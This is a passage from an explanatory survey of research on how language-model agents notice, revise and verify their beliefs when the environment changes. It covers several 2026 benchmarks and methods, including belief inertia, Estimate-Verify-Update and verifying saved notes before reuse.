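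| Benchmark | Found the solution | Used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld (everyday tasks in simulated apps) | Over 90% | At most 6% |

A planted solution offers the agent a much better plan without invalidating its current one. The researchers counted any command that referred to the solution as a use of it. This measure can't distinguish an agent that overlooked the solution from one that avoided it because using it seemed like cheating.

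More reasoning helped on some tasks. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b at its lowest reasoning setting used 18% of the solutions it found, and at its highest it used 46%. On AppWorld, it used almost none at any setting. Removing a file-editing tool roughly doubled the use of solutions on SWE-bench Verified, perhaps because the agents then had to examine their surroundings more closely. But the agents solved fewer of the original tasks without the tool, so removing it is a poor remedy. An instruction to explore before acting improved results on all three original benchmarks, by 2.6% on average.

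Training can make agents less likely to notice unexpected information. A model trained only on AppWorld tasks solved 44% of them in a single attempt, compared with 35% for a model trained on more varied command-line tasks. However, the AppWorld model used the planted solution in only 3.7% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the other model. When each model had ten attempts, the model with more varied training solved more tasks (69% against 66%).

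Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, investigated why agents overlook observations. In one example, an agent in a simulated household sees a knife on a table, then writes that it still needs to find a knife and goes looking for one. The researchers collected 100 such cases from two trained agents. They asked each agent a yes-or-no question about the overlooked fact at three moments and measured how strongly it favored each answer.

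Before acting, the models favored neither answer. After acting but before seeing the result, they strongly favored the wrong one. The result moved them only slightly toward the right answer, and on average they still favored the wrong one. The researchers call this "belief inertia". In these cases, the observation was not enough to overturn the agent's expectation about its action.

When the researchers added a correct description of the environment to the log, the models favored the right answer and succeeded more often. So the models could use the information, although the description may also have included facts that the observation lacked.

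### Not revising

An agent that notices a discrepancy may still keep its old plan or draw the wrong conclusion. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu et al., 2026) tested this with 227 tasks in which an event invalidates the agent's plan partway through, such as ticket prices changing while the agent is buying the cheapest flight. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 35% of the tasks. When three models were given eight attempts at each task, the best of the three still solved fewer than half of the tasks.

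By comparing failed runs with successful ones, the researchers identified three common types of failure:

- *Stale-state execution.* The agent continues with a plan that no longer fits the world, for example by trying a blocked route again and again.
- *Misdiagnosis.* The agent notices that something is wrong but mistakes the cause. In one run, it treated a legal restriction as a technical fault and tried to fix it.
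- *Missing verification.* The agent changes its plan but doesn't check whether the change solved the problem. In one run, it moved resources to where they were needed but never checked whether they were sufficient.

The researchers then used another model to remove such mistakes from successful runs, and trained a small model on the edited runs. In these, the agent diagnosed a failure before retrying, checked the current state before continuing, and verified the result at the end. The small model solved 10.6% of the tasks before training, 23.1% after training on unedited runs, and 25.1% after training on edited ones. Most of the gain therefore came from training on this kind of task rather than from the editing, but the editing also cut tool calls from 33 to 15 per task. The final model, which was also trained with reinforcement learning, solved 27%, still fewer than the best large models.

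Revision is harder when the agent has to infer that an old fact no longer holds. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, give the example of a user who mentions cycling to work every day and, months later, mentions a broken leg. The second message doesn't refer to cycling, but an assistant should no longer recommend it. The benchmark has 400 such scenarios and asks three questions about each:

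1. The first asks directly whether the old fact still holds, for example whether the user still cycles to work.
2. The second takes the old fact for granted, for example by asking for a maintenance plan because the user rides every day.
3. The third mentions neither fact, for example by asking for a commuting plan for the week.

The best model answered 55.2% of the questions correctly. Models often retrieved the newer information but did not use it in their advice. SIPE could work out the consequences of a change from its rules about the world. A language model has to use general knowledge to connect a broken leg with a bicycle, and the log contains no cue to do so.

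In *AdaExploreBench*, agents described the hidden rule the same way before and after it changed in 36% of the episodes where the researchers could compare the two descriptions. They were better at identifying which factors had started or stopped mattering than at recognizing that a familiar factor's effect had reversed.

### Comparing the result with the expected effect

A language-model agent can check its actions against predictions if it writes the predictions down. Some of the screen-operating agents in *Vision in the Era of Agents* do this with screenshots. In a case from *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, an agent tries to open Mark Johnson's profile, but the page loads slowly and a banner pops up. The agent assumes it has reached the right profile and begins to act, although the screen still shows another user's. A check of the expected effect could prevent this in four steps:

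1. Before clicking, the agent notes the effect it expects, which is a page with the name "Mark Johnson" at the top.
2. It clicks, waits for the page to finish loading and takes a new screenshot.
3. It looks for the name in the screenshot.
4. If the name is missing, it finds out why before doing anything else on the page. It may need to wait longer, close the banner or click again.

The comparison requires the model to process another image or more text after each action. If a page loads slowly and the agent takes the screenshot too early, the comparison causes a false alarm. It also misses anything that doesn't appear on the screen, such as whether the website has saved a form.

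*Seeing Isn't Believing* measures the benefit of a similar comparison in text-based simulations of household tasks and science experiments. Its remedy for belief inertia is a method called Estimate-Verify-Update (EVU). After each action, the agent writes down what it expected to happen, compares this with the observation, and rewrites a short summary of the current state. The agent bases its next decision on this summary instead of the growing log.

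Success rates rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points when the researchers only added EVU to a large model's instructions, and by 10.4 points when they trained small models to use it. Extra reasoning alone did not explain the improvement. In one comparison, an agent that reflected on its work several times used more reasoning text than the agent with EVU but succeeded less often (46.3% against 49.8%).

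EVU adds text at every step, but the agent works from a summary instead of rereading the whole log. In a test with a small model, the total text processed per task fell by about a quarter. The researchers warn that the summary may become unreliable when observations are noisy or ambiguous. An error in the summary could also be hard to correct, because the agent no longer has the full log.

EVU's prediction is also less independent of the new observation than a robot's. In the paper's formulas, the model already has that observation when it generates its prediction, so the observation could influence the prediction. A designer could avoid this by having the model record its prediction before the action runs, as in the screenshot example.

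### Keeping an explicit belief state

EVU's summary doesn't give probabilities. *Belief-State Engine* keeps a POMDP belief state in a separate program and gives the language model only the resulting probabilities. In the example with two sensor readings, the model would receive a probability of 0.8 whichever reading came first, so their order could not affect its choice.

In tests on a standard two-door puzzle and a simulated attack on a computer network, this method improved the agent's results and made its decisions more consistent. But the designer has to supply every possible state, the probabilities of moving between states, and the error rates of the observations. This is practical for a small puzzle but rarely for an office computer or a website.

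*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that learns its model of the environment while it works. The agent keeps a record of the current situation, which it restarts with each task, and a separate record of rules about what actions do, which it carries over to later tasks. The soccer robot with the blown fuse needed to correct such a rule, namely that its kicking device moves the ball.

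The agent predicts the outcome of an action, and when the result is different, it proposes rules that could explain the difference. For example, if a chemical breaks down during heating, the cause could be the temperature, the heating time or the container. The agent tests these rules against later observations or in its own experiments. It uses a rule to guide decisions only after independent evidence has supported it, not counting the result that prompted it. If later evidence contradicts the rule, the agent narrows it or stops using it.

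Adding learned rules raised the agents' success rate on simulated household tasks from 45% to 76% with GPT-5.4 and from 43% to 66% with Claude Haiku 4.5. The gains were smaller, 22 and 11 percentage points, when all the agents also had a memory of what earlier actions had done, so a simpler record of past results can provide some of the benefit.

Each experiment uses some of the actions allowed for the task, so the agent runs one only if the result could change a decision. Waiting for independent evidence keeps the agent from learning a false rule from one unlucky event, but it slows the agent's response to a real change. For example, a soccer robot that waited for evidence from a later game would lose the current one.

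### Trusting, verifying or solving again

Agents that save their results for later tasks face another problem, because the world can change between tasks without the agent observing it. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that repays a friend for dinner. The agent looks up the friend's phone number, finds the matching payment account and saves the account for next time. If the number later passes to someone else and the agent uses its saved note, it sends the money to a stranger.

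The agent can trust the note, solve the task again, or verify the note before using it. To make verification easier, Ren and Zhang's system saves each result with the facts it depends on and a way to look them up. In the example, the agent would check whether the phone number still belongs to the same contact and whether the contact still has the same payment account. If both facts hold, it reuses the result; otherwise, it solves the task again. The saved facts resemble the kernels in PLANEX, because changes to any other fact don't affect whether the result can be reused.

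The researchers tested the three strategies on 700 tasks in simulated apps. Each task appeared six times, and in one version of the test, a relevant fact changed after the third. The table shows results for the last three.

| Strategy | Success, no change | Cost per success, no change | Success after a change | Cost per success after a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the note | 83.4% | 1.4 cents | 18.4% | 6.3 cents |
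| Solve again | 72.4% | 3.3 cents | 68.9% | 3.5 cents |
| Verify the note | 80.7% | 1.2 cents | 70.6% | 2.3 cents |

The agent that trusted its notes did best when nothing had changed and by far the worst after a change. In 849 attempts at tasks such as sending money or messages after a change, it acted on the wrong target 143 times, while each of the other two agents did so once. When nothing had changed, the verifying agent was slightly less successful than the trusting one, partly because it discarded valid notes whenever an attempt ran out of steps.

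The best strategy depends on how likely the note is to be valid and how much harm an outdated one would do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that solving a task costs 20 cents, reusing a note costs 2 cents, and acting on an outdated note does $1 of damage. A check costs 1 cent and is always right, and the note is still valid with probability 0.9. The expected costs are then:

- Trust: 2 + 0.1 × 100 = 12 cents
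- Solve again: 20 cents
- Verify: 1 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 4.8 cents

Verifying is the best choice here if the check costs less than 8.2 cents. Above that, trusting the note is cheaper. If an outdated note could do $10 of damage, verifying would be worthwhile up to 16.2 cents, and above that the agent should solve the task again.

A check that covers too many facts causes false alarms. In a separate simulation, Ren and Zhang compared checks for questions about rankings, such as which song a user has played most. A check of the full state rejected valid notes in 41.3% of cases, compared with 2.7% for a check of only the necessary facts. But a narrow check can miss a change. If the agent saves only the three most-played songs, it won't detect a song rising to first place from much further down.

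When an answer depended on a large number of facts, verifying them all cost as much as solving the task again. The checks in the table also required people to write a procedure for each type of task. For 87 unfamiliar tasks, a language model wrote the checks instead. After a change, this version succeeded about as often as an agent that solved every task again (55.9% against 55.2%), at 23% lower cost.
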